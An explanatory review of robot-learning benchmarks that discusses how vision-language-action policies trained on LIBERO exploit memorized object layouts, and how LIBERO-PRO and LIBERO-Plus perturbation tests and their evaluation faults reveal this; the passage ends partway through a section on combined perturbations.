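# Layout and Scene Memorization in Robot Learning Benchmarks

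## How robot policies are trained and scored

In robot learning, robots learn how to move from data instead of following hand-written rules. The robot learns a policy, a program that turns camera images, joint readings and usually a written instruction into motions. Researchers compare policies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, often simulated, such as putting a can in a basket. On the most widely used benchmark, many policies succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But its test scenes are nearly the same as its training scenes, so a policy can score well by layout memorization, which means acting on where objects were in training instead of where they are now. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects in *LIBERO-PRO*, the success rates of several of these high-scoring policies collapsed. Readers therefore need to know what a policy learned from and what counted as success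 to judge a score of 90%.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most current policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands at every moment. One successful recording is a demonstration. Training turns the recordings into a prediction problem: given what the cameras showed up to time t, predict the command the person gave at time t. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use the standard form of this objective, behavioral cloning. For a single task T it amounts to choosing the policy π that minimizes

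average over demonstrations of Σₜ L( π(o₁, …, oₜ ; T), aₜ )

where o₁ to oₜ are the observations so far, aₜ is the person's action, and L is a penalty that grows as the predicted action departs from the recorded one. Nothing in the formula refers to the can, the basket or success. It measures agreement with recorded actions on recorded observations, and only that.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It usually starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) describes the interface. At each decision, the model receives the current image, the instruction and the robot's physical state (such as the pose of its arm and gripper), and it returns a "chunk" of the next H actions. In a common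 format, each action is seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the model receives a new image.

Designs differ mainly in how they produce actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. It takes one image and an instruction and generates actions the way a language model generates words. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that action symbols replace the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary, and that training penalizes errors only on those symbols. The model in *π0* (2024) takes two or three images plus the joint angles and uses flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into a smooth stretch of motion over several small steps. *π*0.6* (2025)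 describes a later model in the same family that accepts prompts such as "make me an espresso" and outputs joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. In all these designs, imitation training teaches the model to reproduce the demonstrated action.

### LIBERO's tasks

LIBERO, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, serves as the running example here. It has 130 simulated tabletop tasks, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each. Papers on VLAs mostly report four suites of ten tasks:

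- **Spatial:** put a bowl on a plate, where two identical bowls differ only in where they stand.
- **Object:** pick up and place a different object in each task.
- **Goal:** do different things with the same objects in the same arrangement.
- **Long:** carry out longer tasks with several stages (also called LIBERO-10).

The full dataset for these forty tasks has 2,000 demonstrations, but *ELMO* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, used a copy with 1,693.

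Liu and colleagues built this benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and loses access to data from earlier tasks. One of their main questions was whether the robot forgets those tasks. Retesting it in the scenes where it learned is reasonable for that purpose, since a robot that has forgotten the first task after learning the seventh will fail even there. The suite names also describe the task sequence. "Spatial" means that spatial relations change from one task to the next, not that anything spatial changes between training and test.

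Under the usual protocol, a policy trains on demonstrations of the same tasks it is tested on. Descriptions of the suites can make this easy to miss. *Variational Cognitive Memory Abstraction for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), for example, describes the Spatial suite as a test of "generalization across different object positions and scene layouts" and the Object suite as a test of unseen object combinations.

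Zhou and colleagues write a task as T = (l, e, G), where l is the instruction, e is the environment and G is the success check. The environment is e = (W, O, R₀), where W is the visual setting, O is the set of objects and R₀ is the starting layout. In this notation, training and test overlap as follows for a task with a soup can.

| Part of the task | Example | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, l | "Put the soup can in the basket" | Same |
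| Visual setting, W | Table, background, textures, lighting | Same |
| Objects, O | Can, basket, other groceries | Same |
| Starting layout, R₀ | Where each thing stands | Slightly shifted |
| Success check, G | The can is in the basket | Same |

The shifts in starting position are small. Liu and colleagues print the scene file for one task, opening the top drawer of a cabinet and putting a bowl in it. The bowl starts inside a five-centimeter square, always at the same rotation, and the cabinet starts inside a two-centimeter square. Zhou and colleagues call LIBERO's variations "so subtle as to be visually imperceptible".

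### How an episode becomes a score

An episode is one attempt by a policy at a task, from a starting state to success or timeout. *ELMO* describes the current routine, in which the simulator first restores one of the benchmark's stored starting states and runs ten steps with the arm still and the gripper open so that the objects settle. The policy then has 280 steps to finish a task in Spatial or Object, 300 in Goal and 520 in Long, which is between 14 and 26 seconds at the simulator's 20 steps per second.

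The success check is a list of simple conditions on the simulator's state. The drawer task requires the top drawer to be open and the bowl to be in it, and an episode succeeds as soon as both conditions hold. Researchers typically run 50 episodes per task from the official starting states, as *PAIR* (2026) does, for a total of 500 per suite. The success rate is the share of episodes that succeed.

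So each episode is scored only as a success or a failure. An arm that bumps the milk on its way to the can still succeeds if the can ends up in the basket. An arm that misses the can by a centimeter scores zero, and so does one that closes its gripper on bare table, although the two failures have very different causes.

### How much rests on LIBERO

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) counted 551 arXiv papers that had reported results on LIBERO as of May 21, 2026, including 79 that first appeared in March 2026. Both figures are lower bounds because they counted only papers in whose text they found a score, and they left out several citation databases. Their audit covers LIBERO and four other benchmarks, and it found that a small network without any language input can nearly match the best LIBERO scores.

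*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) provides four simulated desks, each with a drawer, a sliding door, switches and colored blocks, and 24 hours of recordings of people playing with them by remote control. A policy must carry out chains of five instructions. In the hardest version, it trains on three desks and is tested on the fourth.

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimplerEnv, which tests policies trained on real-robot data in simulated copies of two common robot set-ups. SimplerEnv is meant to rank policies in the order a real test would, without necessarily reproducing their real success rates.

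*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) combines ten floor plans with twelve styles to make 120 simulated kitchens, and it includes 2,509 objects and 100 tasks. For the 25 basic tasks, people recorded each demonstration in a randomly chosen kitchen.

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes 50 tasks for two-armed robots and a library of 731 objects. Its software randomizes clutter, lighting, background textures, table height and the wording of the instruction.

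### Why the training loss does not settle the matter

Suppose the soup can stands at the same point p in all 50 demonstrations, and the person steers the gripper to p every time. A policy that finds the can in the image and goes to it would fit these recordings, but so would one that ignores the image and goes to p. Both produce the same motion on every training frame, so they have the same loss, whatever penalty L the designers chose. Adding 5,000 more demonstrations with the can at p, or using a bigger network, would not change this. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) makes this point about LIBERO, saying that with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, a policy "has no reason to separate them, whatever its size", where "them" includes what an object is and where it stands.

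Even small variations in the can's starting position affect the loss. If the can is equally likely to start anywhere in a square of side w, a policy that always aims at the center has a mean squared error of w²/6. For LIBERO's five-centimeter square, that is about 4 cm², or a typical miss of two centimeters. For a 50-centimeter square, the typical miss would be 20 centimeters and the squared error a hundred times larger. Training on the small square therefore only weakly penalizes a policy that ignores where the can is. A third policy can avoid even this penalty by moving to the memorized position p, then using the robot's wrist camera to correct the last few centimeters. It can fit the jittered demonstrations perfectly without learning to find a can on the far side of the table.

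The instruction can play a similar role. Liu and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with bare labels such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well their policies learned the Long suite. A policy that treats "soup" as a label can learn to associate it with p, and will then seem to follow instructions as long as the soup stays at p.

### Telling the failures apart

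Layout memorization is one kind of shortcut. A shortcut is any feature that predicts the right action in the training data but does not determine it, such as the can's usual position or a camera angle that always accompanies one task. Weak generalization is a different fault, in which the policy uses its observations but fails in conditions outside its training data. Any of these can lower the success rate in a changed scene, so the rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

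The arm's path is more informative. If the can is moved 20 centimeters and the gripper closes on the empty place where it used to be, the policy has memorized the layout. If the gripper reaches the can but fumbles the grasp because no demonstration approached a can from that side, the policy has found the can but generalizes weakly. Zhou and colleagues also tried removing the target, replacing it with an unrelated object, and replacing the instruction with a string of nonsense letters. Their policy made nearly the same motion in every case, which means it was not responding to the changes.

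If the arm returns to the soup's old place, either the familiar scene or the word "soup" might have prompted it. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two by leaving the scene unchanged, naming another object in the instruction, such as the ketchup, and recording where the gripper first closes. This works when the ketchup stands somewhere other than where it stood in its own training scenes. An arm that goes to the soup's place is following the scene, while one that goes to the ketchup's old place is following a location tied to the word. Only an arm that reaches the ketchup itself has located the requested object. They found both shortcuts across six VLAs.

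The camera-angle shortcut needs a similar cross-check, since a policy could fail at a completely new angle just because it is unfamiliar. Suppose the training data always show the soup task from the left and the ketchup task from the right. A tester can then ask for the soup with the camera on the right. Both views are familiar, so if the arm goes for the ketchup, the policy is using the camera angle to choose the task.

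Jiang and colleagues raise the same worry about perturbation tests in general. A can 20 centimeters from its usual place, for example, is outside the training data, so a drop in success might reflect only weak generalization. They propose in-distribution resampling, which redraws the test conditions from the range that training covered. If success falls there, unfamiliar inputs cannot be the explanation. CALVIN suits this check well because its blocks start in many positions during training, while the official test always puts them in the same ones. LIBERO suits it poorly, at least for layout, because its training range is only a few centimeters wide. A policy that heads for the middle of a five-centimeter square and corrects at the end will pass any redraw inside that square. Exposing such a policy requires moving the object farther than the demonstrations did and watching where the arm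 goes.

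## LIBERO-PRO and tests that move the target object

Zhou and colleagues made LIBERO-PRO by changing LIBERO's test scenes and leaving its training data alone. To motivate it, they report that their policy moved in nearly the same way when they removed or replaced the target or gave a nonsense instruction. The arm's plotted path also hardly changed when they moved the target. In one example, a can of alphabet soup stood where the salad dressing belonged, and the policy grasped the can anyway.

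Removing the target object is the most informative change. A policy might miss a moved object because it generalizes poorly, but if it still reaches for the spot where a removed object used to be, it must be responding to something other than the object, such as the rest of the scene or the instruction.

The result with the nonsense instruction suggests that the scene alone was enough to determine the motion. Hou and Zhao (2026) changed the meaning of instructions while keeping the tabletop fixed and found that current VLAs largely ignore the instructions. They point to LIBERO's design, which assigns one task to each layout, so a policy can infer the motion from the scene. The Goal suite is an exception because its ten tasks share one scene.

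Plotted paths show that this failure occurs but not how often. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, supply counts for π0.5, the successor to π0. They altered the scene or the instruction in 381 episodes and labeled what the arm did:

- In 52% it carried out the original task.
- In 15% it carried out some other task from its training.
- In 27% it did what the change required, or nearly so.
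- In 4% it made no coherent motion.

The few remaining episodes mixed pieces of different tasks. A second annotator labeled 117 of the episodes and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the arm was repeating a familiar behavior.

The 15% suggest that policies do not ignore language completely. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 performed a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 episodes. A policy that ignored the words would mostly have performed the original task. The new wording changed what π0.5 did, but the policy performed another motion it had already learned instead of the one requested.

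### The five perturbations

LIBERO-PRO tests five kinds of change one at a time, with the usual 50 episodes per task. For the wording test, Zhou and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of every instruction. For the task test, they changed the requested object or action along with the success check, using only objects and actions that occur somewhere in the training data. They tested OpenVLA with four sets of weights, one trained on each suite, and π0 and π0.5 with a single set each.

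The table averages the four suites, using the scores on the leaderboard that Zhou and colleagues maintain.

| Perturbation | What changes | Does the trained motion still work? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | Color, texture or size | Usually | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Position | Objects trade places | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Wording | Same request, other words | Yes | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
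| Task | New target or action | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Environment | Another table and room | Unclear | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Total | | | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

π0.5 is the only one of the three with any success on moved objects, and its average conceals an odd pattern. Its position score on the Goal suite is 0.38, but it does not succeed about 38% of the time on each task. It succeeds in 88% to 98% of episodes on four tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and in none on the other six. OpenVLA and π0 score zero on the same four tasks, so the familiar motion probably does not solve them. π0.5 seems to cope with some rearrangements completely and with others not at all.

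### How the total hides the failure

OpenVLA scores zero on every position and task cell, yet its total is 0.52. The total is the mean of twenty cells (five perturbations in four suites), and only the eight position and task cells require a new motion. OpenVLA's total comes entirely from the other twelve, where it averages 0.86. A policy that repeated its training motions flawlessly, whatever was on the table, could reach 0.60.

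The total also obscures differences between policies. π0.5 leads OpenVLA by only 0.01, because OpenVLA's higher environment score nearly cancels π0.5's advantage on moved objects. Three other leaderboard entries, MolmoAct, NORA and X-VLA, have no environment scores, so their totals average only the other sixteen cells. On those sixteen, OpenVLA would have 0.48, close to X-VLA's 0.46.

Singh and Kanjilal therefore average the columns in two groups. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.96 on appearance and wording, but 0.00, 0.00 and 0.11 on position and task. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction because only changes to position and task require a different action. A policy can score well on appearance and wording either by perceiving the scene or by replaying memorized actions, so high scores there cannot show that it has stopped relying on the layout. Those scores still matter,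 because a policy that failed when a cup changed color would be of little use.

### The instruction that never reached the policy

Zhou and colleagues also write that the models cannot "correctly follow slightly rephrased task instructions", but their scores for rephrased instructions do not support this. All twelve lie between 0.82 and 0.98, and the lowest, π0's score on the Long suite, equals its score with the original wording. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept the scores but attribute their stability to overfitting, which is a different and more plausible claim.

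A fault found in 2026 means that the column may not have tested paraphrases. Each LIBERO-PRO task file contains the new instruction, but the released evaluation code takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. A policy run this way receives the old wording in the wording test, so that test repeats the unperturbed one. The problem is worse in the task test, where a policy might be given the instruction "pick up the mug" while the success check checks for the butter, so that obeying the instruction guarantees failure. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault and recommend reading the instruction from inside the file.

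Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each leaderboard entry had received, but they cite an independent rerun of π0.5, posted in a discussion thread on the project's code page. In that rerun, the task score rose from 0.04 with the old instruction to 0.26 with the new one. The leaderboard lists 0.01. A forum post is weak evidence by itself, but Chen and colleagues ran the corrected test separately and also got 0.26. They also tested a second policy, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The scores, averaged over the four suites, are as follows.

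| Perturbation | π0.5, leaderboard | π0.5, corrected run | GR00T-N1.7, corrected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appearance | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Position | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Wording | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Task | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

With real paraphrases, neither policy loses more than five percentage points on any suite, so the claim that policies are sensitive to wording does not hold for these two.

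The task result still holds, but it is weaker. A score of 0.26 is much better than 0.01 but still very poor compared with 0.96 on the unperturbed tasks. Scores range from 0.11 on the Object suite to 0.53 on Spatial. To check whether some of the rewritten tasks were impossible, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that reads the target's name from the instruction and takes the object's exact position from the simulator. It completed 90 of 100 episodes of the Object task test, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%. The tasks can therefore be done, although the program did not have to find anything in a camera image.

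One discrepancy remains in the object-appearance test on the Long suite, where π0.5 scores 0.92 on the leaderboard but 0.67 in the corrected run. The instruction fault cannot explain this gap, because the test keeps the original wording. Changing an object's appearance may hurt performance more than the leaderboard suggests.

The environment column has the weakest support. The public release lacks the files for this test, so Chen and colleagues left it out, and Singh and Kanjilal generated the files with the benchmark's own code. That code moves each task to a living-room table, where five of the ten Long tasks already take place, so the test changes nothing for half of that suite. Zhou and colleagues also warn that replacing the environment sometimes makes the objects on the table move randomly, for reasons they had not found. OpenVLA's environment score is 0.98 on Goal and 0.00 on Object,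 but the zero is hard to attribute to the policy because the objects may have been moving.

### Trading places and shifting the target

LIBERO-PRO uses "position" for two different tests, which Singh and Kanjilal distinguished using the released files. The leaderboard uses the swap test, which exchanges the starting positions of an object from the task and another object from a fixed list. It covers all forty tasks, and the distance moved depends on which objects are swapped. After a swap, another object is usually where the target used to be, so a policy that returns to the old position will pick up the wrong object.

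The shift test exists only for the Object suite. It moves only the object to be picked up, along one axis of the table, with five levels per axis. Zhou and colleagues plot success against these levels in "units" they do not define. In their plot, OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond 0.2 units and π0.5 fails beyond 0.4. Each step of 0.1 is seven centimeters in the released files, so those limits are 14 and 28 centimeters.

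Singh and Kanjilal ran the official LIBERO version of π0.5 for 200 episodes at each level. It solved all 200 when the target was in its usual place.

| Shift of the target | Success along x | Success along y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 cm | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 14 cm | 0.595 | 0.61 |
| 21 cm | 0.395 | 0.185 |
| 28 cm | 0.105 | 0.07 |
| 35 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The benchmark itself causes some of the failures in the last row. At 35 centimeters along x, the target starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. At the same distance along y, the files place the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth file does not load. No policy could solve those episodes, but π0.5 also failed every solvable episode at 35 centimeters. The problem barely affects shorter distances. Every episode is solvable up to 21 centimeters, and π0.5 has already lost most of its success by that distance.

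### Whether a gradual decline fits replay

A policy that only replays stored coordinates would close its gripper on the old spot wherever the target is. The gripper on LIBERO's simulated arm opens about eight centimeters, so a target that has moved seven centimeters is mostly outside the fingers, and one that has moved 14 is well outside them. Such a policy's success rate should therefore fall to almost zero within the first step or two of displacement. However, π0.5 still succeeds in 91% of episodes when the target moves seven centimeters along x, and in about 60% when it moves 14.

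The curve averages ten tasks, and a smooth average can hide sudden drops that occur at different distances in different tasks. Replay still would not explain the curve, because it would cause all the drops within the first few centimeters.

A mixed strategy fits better, in which the policy heads for a remembered place and uses the cameras to correct its approach. Such corrections should become harder as the target moves farther away, and they should depend on how often the policy gets a new image. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, tested the effect of new images on the Object suite. They found that the target stays in the same place across the 50 official starting states in six of the suite's ten tasks, and moves by less than two centimeters in the other four. They shifted the target by 4 to 12 centimeters and kept the 27 of 50 shifted set-ups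 in which a separate VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time, so the complaint about impossible episodes does not apply.

In its default configuration, π0.5 carries out 50 actions, or two and a half seconds of motion, before it receives a new image. With this setting, it succeeded in 40.2% of the shifted episodes. When Ide and colleagues gave it a new image after every ten actions and changed nothing else about the policy, it succeeded in 89.5%. A policy that was replaying a path would not have gained 49 points from extra images. The displacement curve in the table was measured with a new image every five actions, which is even more favorable, so π0.5 would probably decline faster in its default configuration.

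Other policies behave more like replay, a difference that standard LIBERO scores don't show. With an image every ten actions, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeed in about 98% of the standard episodes, but X-VLA succeeds in only 22.1% of the shifted ones. It succeeded in 22.3% with an image every 30 actions, so the extra images didn't help. π0 succeeded in 12.9% of the shifted episodes.

If π0.5 can follow a target that moves ten centimeters, its poor result on the swap test (0.195 in the run that produced the displacement curve) needs a separate explanation. Chen and colleagues found one by combining the two kinds of change. With the instruction unchanged, they did the following:

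- They shifted the target by ten centimeters, and the arm followed it in 25 of 30 episodes.
- They exchanged the target with another object, and the arm kept its old choice in 25 of 30.
- They exchanged the objects and then shifted the one now in the target's old place by ten centimeters. In all nine episodes the arm followed that wrong object to its new position.

They conclude that the failures are "neither fixed-coordinate replay nor a complete loss of visual feedback". In these episodes π0.5 picks its target by location and then uses vision to reach whatever is there. This is still layout memorization, but it affects the choice of target more than the arm's movement. It also explains why the two position tests give different results, since a small shift leaves the right object nearest to the remembered place, while a swap puts a wrong one there.

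### More training in the same places

If narrow demonstrations cause the problem, adding more of the same kind should not fix it. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of the original LIBERO demonstrations, with the same number of training steps each time. As the number of demonstrations increased, success on the swap test barely changed on three suites and fell on the Object suite, from 39.6% to 35.8% to 23.8%. These are single training runs, so the fall may be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

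Ide and colleagues took the version of π0.5 already trained on LIBERO and trained it further on single tasks, using scripted demonstrations that never began with the target in a shifted position. During this training, success on shifted targets fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. On one task it fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, while standard success stayed at 100%. Further training on LIBERO's own human demonstrations reduced success on shifted targets by less, 6.6 points on average, and changed the standard score by less than one point. In both cases, most of the decline did not show up in the standard score.

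### What survives the corrections

The main finding of LIBERO-PRO holds up. Policies that score above 90% on LIBERO lose most of that success when objects swap places. The instruction fault does not affect this result because the swap test does not change the instructions. GR00T-N1.7, which is not on the leaderboard, scores 0.01 on the swap test. The finding that policies usually fail at new tasks also holds up, though they succeed about a quarter of the time rather than never.

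LIBERO-PRO's numbers need less revision than its explanation, which attributes the high scores to "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". For π0.5, the claim about layouts is well supported, but the claim about action sequences is too strong, given how far the model can follow a displaced target. The labeled episodes also address much of the objection that π0.5's low score on moved objects might reflect only weak generalization, since an arm that smoothly picks up the wrong object from the target's original position is not merely struggling with an unfamiliar scene.

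OpenVLA fits the original description much more closely. In *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it after training with the target at one of two positions. It succeeded only when the target was at one of those positions, and then in at most 50% of attempts. The arm went to one of the two at random, without using its camera to check which one held the object.

Choosing at random between the two positions would also give a ceiling of 50%. If the target had stayed in one place during training and testing, the same behavior could have scored close to 100%, which is roughly the situation in LIBERO's Object suite. The result is slightly at odds with LIBERO-PRO's displacement plot, where OpenVLA fails only beyond 14 centimeters and so presumably has some success at shorter distances. Differences in training data or set-up might explain this. Pang and colleagues needed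 only a second training position to expose the behavior, and they didn't have to move the target anywhere the policy had not seen it.

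## LIBERO-Plus and tests that change the camera, the robot's start and the scene

LIBERO-PRO does not change the camera or the robot's starting pose. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed both in *LIBERO-Plus*, along with five other features of LIBERO's test scenes, and tested ten policies trained on the ordinary demonstrations. Changing the camera or the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. π0 succeeded in 94.2% of unperturbed episodes, but in only 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose.

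### The seven factors

| Factor | What changes | Range | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance, position and aim of the third-person camera | Up to twice the distance; 15° to 75° around the scene; 2° to 10° of turn | 1,599 |
| Robot start | The arm's joint angles | 0.1 to 0.5 radians overall | 1,550 |
| Instruction | Irrelevant context, indirect descriptions, added reasoning | Three kinds of rewrite | 1,537 |
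| Lighting | Color, direction, highlights, shadows | Four kinds of change | 1,142 |
| Background | Walls, tabletop or floor | 950 textures | 1,076 |
| Image noise | Blur, fog, distortion as if through glass | Five strengths | 1,601 |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or a moved and turned target | 416 possible extra objects | 1,525 |

Fei and colleagues first generated 500 variants per factor in each of the four suites, or 14,000 in all. They dropped the variants that all or most of their baseline policies could solve and rebalanced the rest, which left 10,030. The final benchmark lacks the easiest variants, so its scores don't measure the share of all changed scenes a policy can handle. The filter made little difference, though. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA, scored 59.7% on the camera variants before filtering and 56.4% afterwards.

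Each task also has a difficulty level from one to five, based on how many of four 2025 policies solved it. The levels are therefore a poor measure of how much the task was changed.

The abstract calls the perturbations "modest", which is fair for a camera that turns by 2° but not for one that swings 75° around the table. The scores average over the whole range, so π0's 15.8% does not show how well it would handle a slight bump to the camera.

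### Results by factor

These are success rates in percent before filtering, for six of the ten policies. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that compresses motions into word-like symbols, and UniVLA learned part of its action vocabulary from video.

| Policy | Unperturbed | Camera | Robot start | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
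| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Averaged over all ten policies, changing the camera lowers the success rate by 62 points, and changing the robot's start lowers it by 60. The drop is 40 points for noise, 30 each for layout and lighting, 25 for instructions and 23 for background.

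To make extra training data, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in changed scenes and kept the runs that succeeded, which indicates which changes require a new motion. Replay worked with new cameras, instructions, lighting, backgrounds and noise, and in scenes with extra objects. They left out moved targets because replay was unreliable there, and they made no data with a changed robot start. So the old motion still solves the task for five of the seven factors, which account for 6,955 of the 10,030 tests. A policy that repeated its training motions perfectly, regardless of camera input, could score about 69%, plus any successes in scenes that only add objects. LIBERO-PRO's total score has the same weakness.

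A policy that ignored its cameras would be unaffected when a camera moved, but all ten policies lost between 19 and 91 points. This is evidence that they use their images, though how they use them is still an open question.

A policy might fail when the camera moves because it uses the image only to recognize the scene and call up a stored motion, and it doesn't recognize the scene from the new view. Or it might find the object in the image but move the arm to the wrong place, because the correct motion for a given image location depends on the camera's position. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) isolate the second possibility in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their policy, w²VLA, receives a map of the target's location in each image. For the LIBERO tests, they took object outlines from the simulator, so the policy did not have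 to find the target itself. It succeeded in 88.6% of ordinary episodes but only 9.8% with a moved camera. They explain that w²VLA had learned to convert image locations into arm movements for only one camera position.

That is weak generalization, and it can occur without layout memorization or a camera shortcut. The result does not prove that π0 fails for the same reason, because π0 also has to find the target.

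A wrist camera avoids much of the conversion problem because it moves with the gripper. If the can appears to the left in the wrist image, the gripper has to go left, wherever the other camera is. Without its wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT falls from 59.7% to 16.8% on the camera tests and from 76.7% to 51.4% under noise. But having a wrist camera doesn't guarantee a good score on the camera tests. π0 also takes more than one camera image, and it does no better on them than OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera.

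Changing the robot's start detects a kind of replay that the camera test misses. In LIBERO, each action moves the gripper a small step from its current position. A stored series of steps that starts ten centimeters too far left will end ten centimeters too far left and miss the can. Replay would explain the low scores, but so would a policy that wasn't trained with the arm in such poses and can't continue from them. Fei and colleagues showed some failed episodes in which the arm misses the target, but they did not count how often the miss matched the starting offset, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

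### Distractors, black images and altered instructions

Fei and colleagues followed up with four tests meant to show what the policies rely on. The first separated the layout factor into adding unfamiliar objects and moving the target. For five of the policies, including π0 and UniVLA, adding objects reduced performance very little and moving the target reduced it much more, so confusion by clutter does not explain their layout drop. Fei and colleagues also take the small effect of added objects to mean that the policies attend to the target, but those objects would also have little effect on a policy that sends the arm to a remembered place. The larger drop when the target moves, like the result of LIBERO-PRO's shift test, cannot by itself distinguish memorization from weak generalization.

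The split also explains why π0 scores 70.4% on LIBERO-Plus's layout tests, although Zhou and colleagues measured zero when objects traded places. Many of these tests leave the target where it was, and those that move it keep it in the same position relative to its neighbors, so the bowl next to the cookie box stays next to it.

The second test replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when every camera was black, so the policies weren't replaying a stored motion without using the images. This result doesn't show that they use images to locate objects, because a policy that only recognizes the scene would also fail, and black frames are unlike anything in training.

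Fei and colleagues then blacked out only the third-person camera. Three policies that had coped well with lighting changes still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. They conclude that the wrist camera provides close-range information that lighting changes barely affect. That seems right, but the objects were presumably still in their usual places, so the policies could have succeeded by moving to a remembered spot and correcting their motion near the end.

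LIBERO-Plus then tested the models with blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without instructions as with them on the Object suite, and did much worse only on the Long suite. Its tolerance of rewritten instructions on the Object suite therefore doesn't require understanding language.

Fei and colleagues go further and conclude that almost all the models ignore instructions, but their results by suite do not support this. With rewritten instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on Object and 87.0% on Long, but only 53.2% on Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Seven of the ten policies also scored lowest on Goal when the instructions were rewritten. Rewording matters most where a policy needs the instruction to tell which task to do, and this effect is not visible in the average over the four suites.

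*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides similar evidence by replacing every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still succeeded in 72.8% of episodes on Long and 56.2% on Object, but only 10.8% on Goal, about what choosing randomly among ten tasks would give. π0 succeeded in 2.2% on Goal. Both policies clearly need the instruction on Goal. Even on Object, π0.5 lost about 40 percentage points, either because it uses the words or because an unfamiliar instruction disrupts it.

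The last test kept the scene but named a different target. For example, an instruction to pick up the alphabet soup became one to pick up the butter, and the success check changed to match. Success fell nearly to zero, and in nearly all the episodes that Fei and colleagues examined, the arm fetched the original object. This rules out keyword matching, since a policy that picked out the noun would have gone for the butter. Like the episodes that Chen and colleagues labeled, it is also evidence that weak generalization isn't the whole explanation. But Fei and colleagues ran the test on the Object suite, where the scene most fully determines the task, so the result is close to a worst case. π0.5 did far better at altered tasks on Spatial than on Object in the corrected LIBERO-PRO runs.

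### Two changes at once

A robot in a new kitchen faces a new camera angle and new lighting together. To find out whether such changes compound, Fei and colleagues defined a measure of interaction. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Let S be the sum of the four. Dividing each rate by S gives the share of all successes that would fall under each condition if every condition had equally many trials. The measure is the covariance of the two changes among the successes:

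Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

This simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₁ s₀₀ − s₁₀ s₀₁) / S²

So Δ is zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀ s₀₁ / s₀₀, meaning the second change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the first is present. A negative Δ means the two changes together remove more successes than that.

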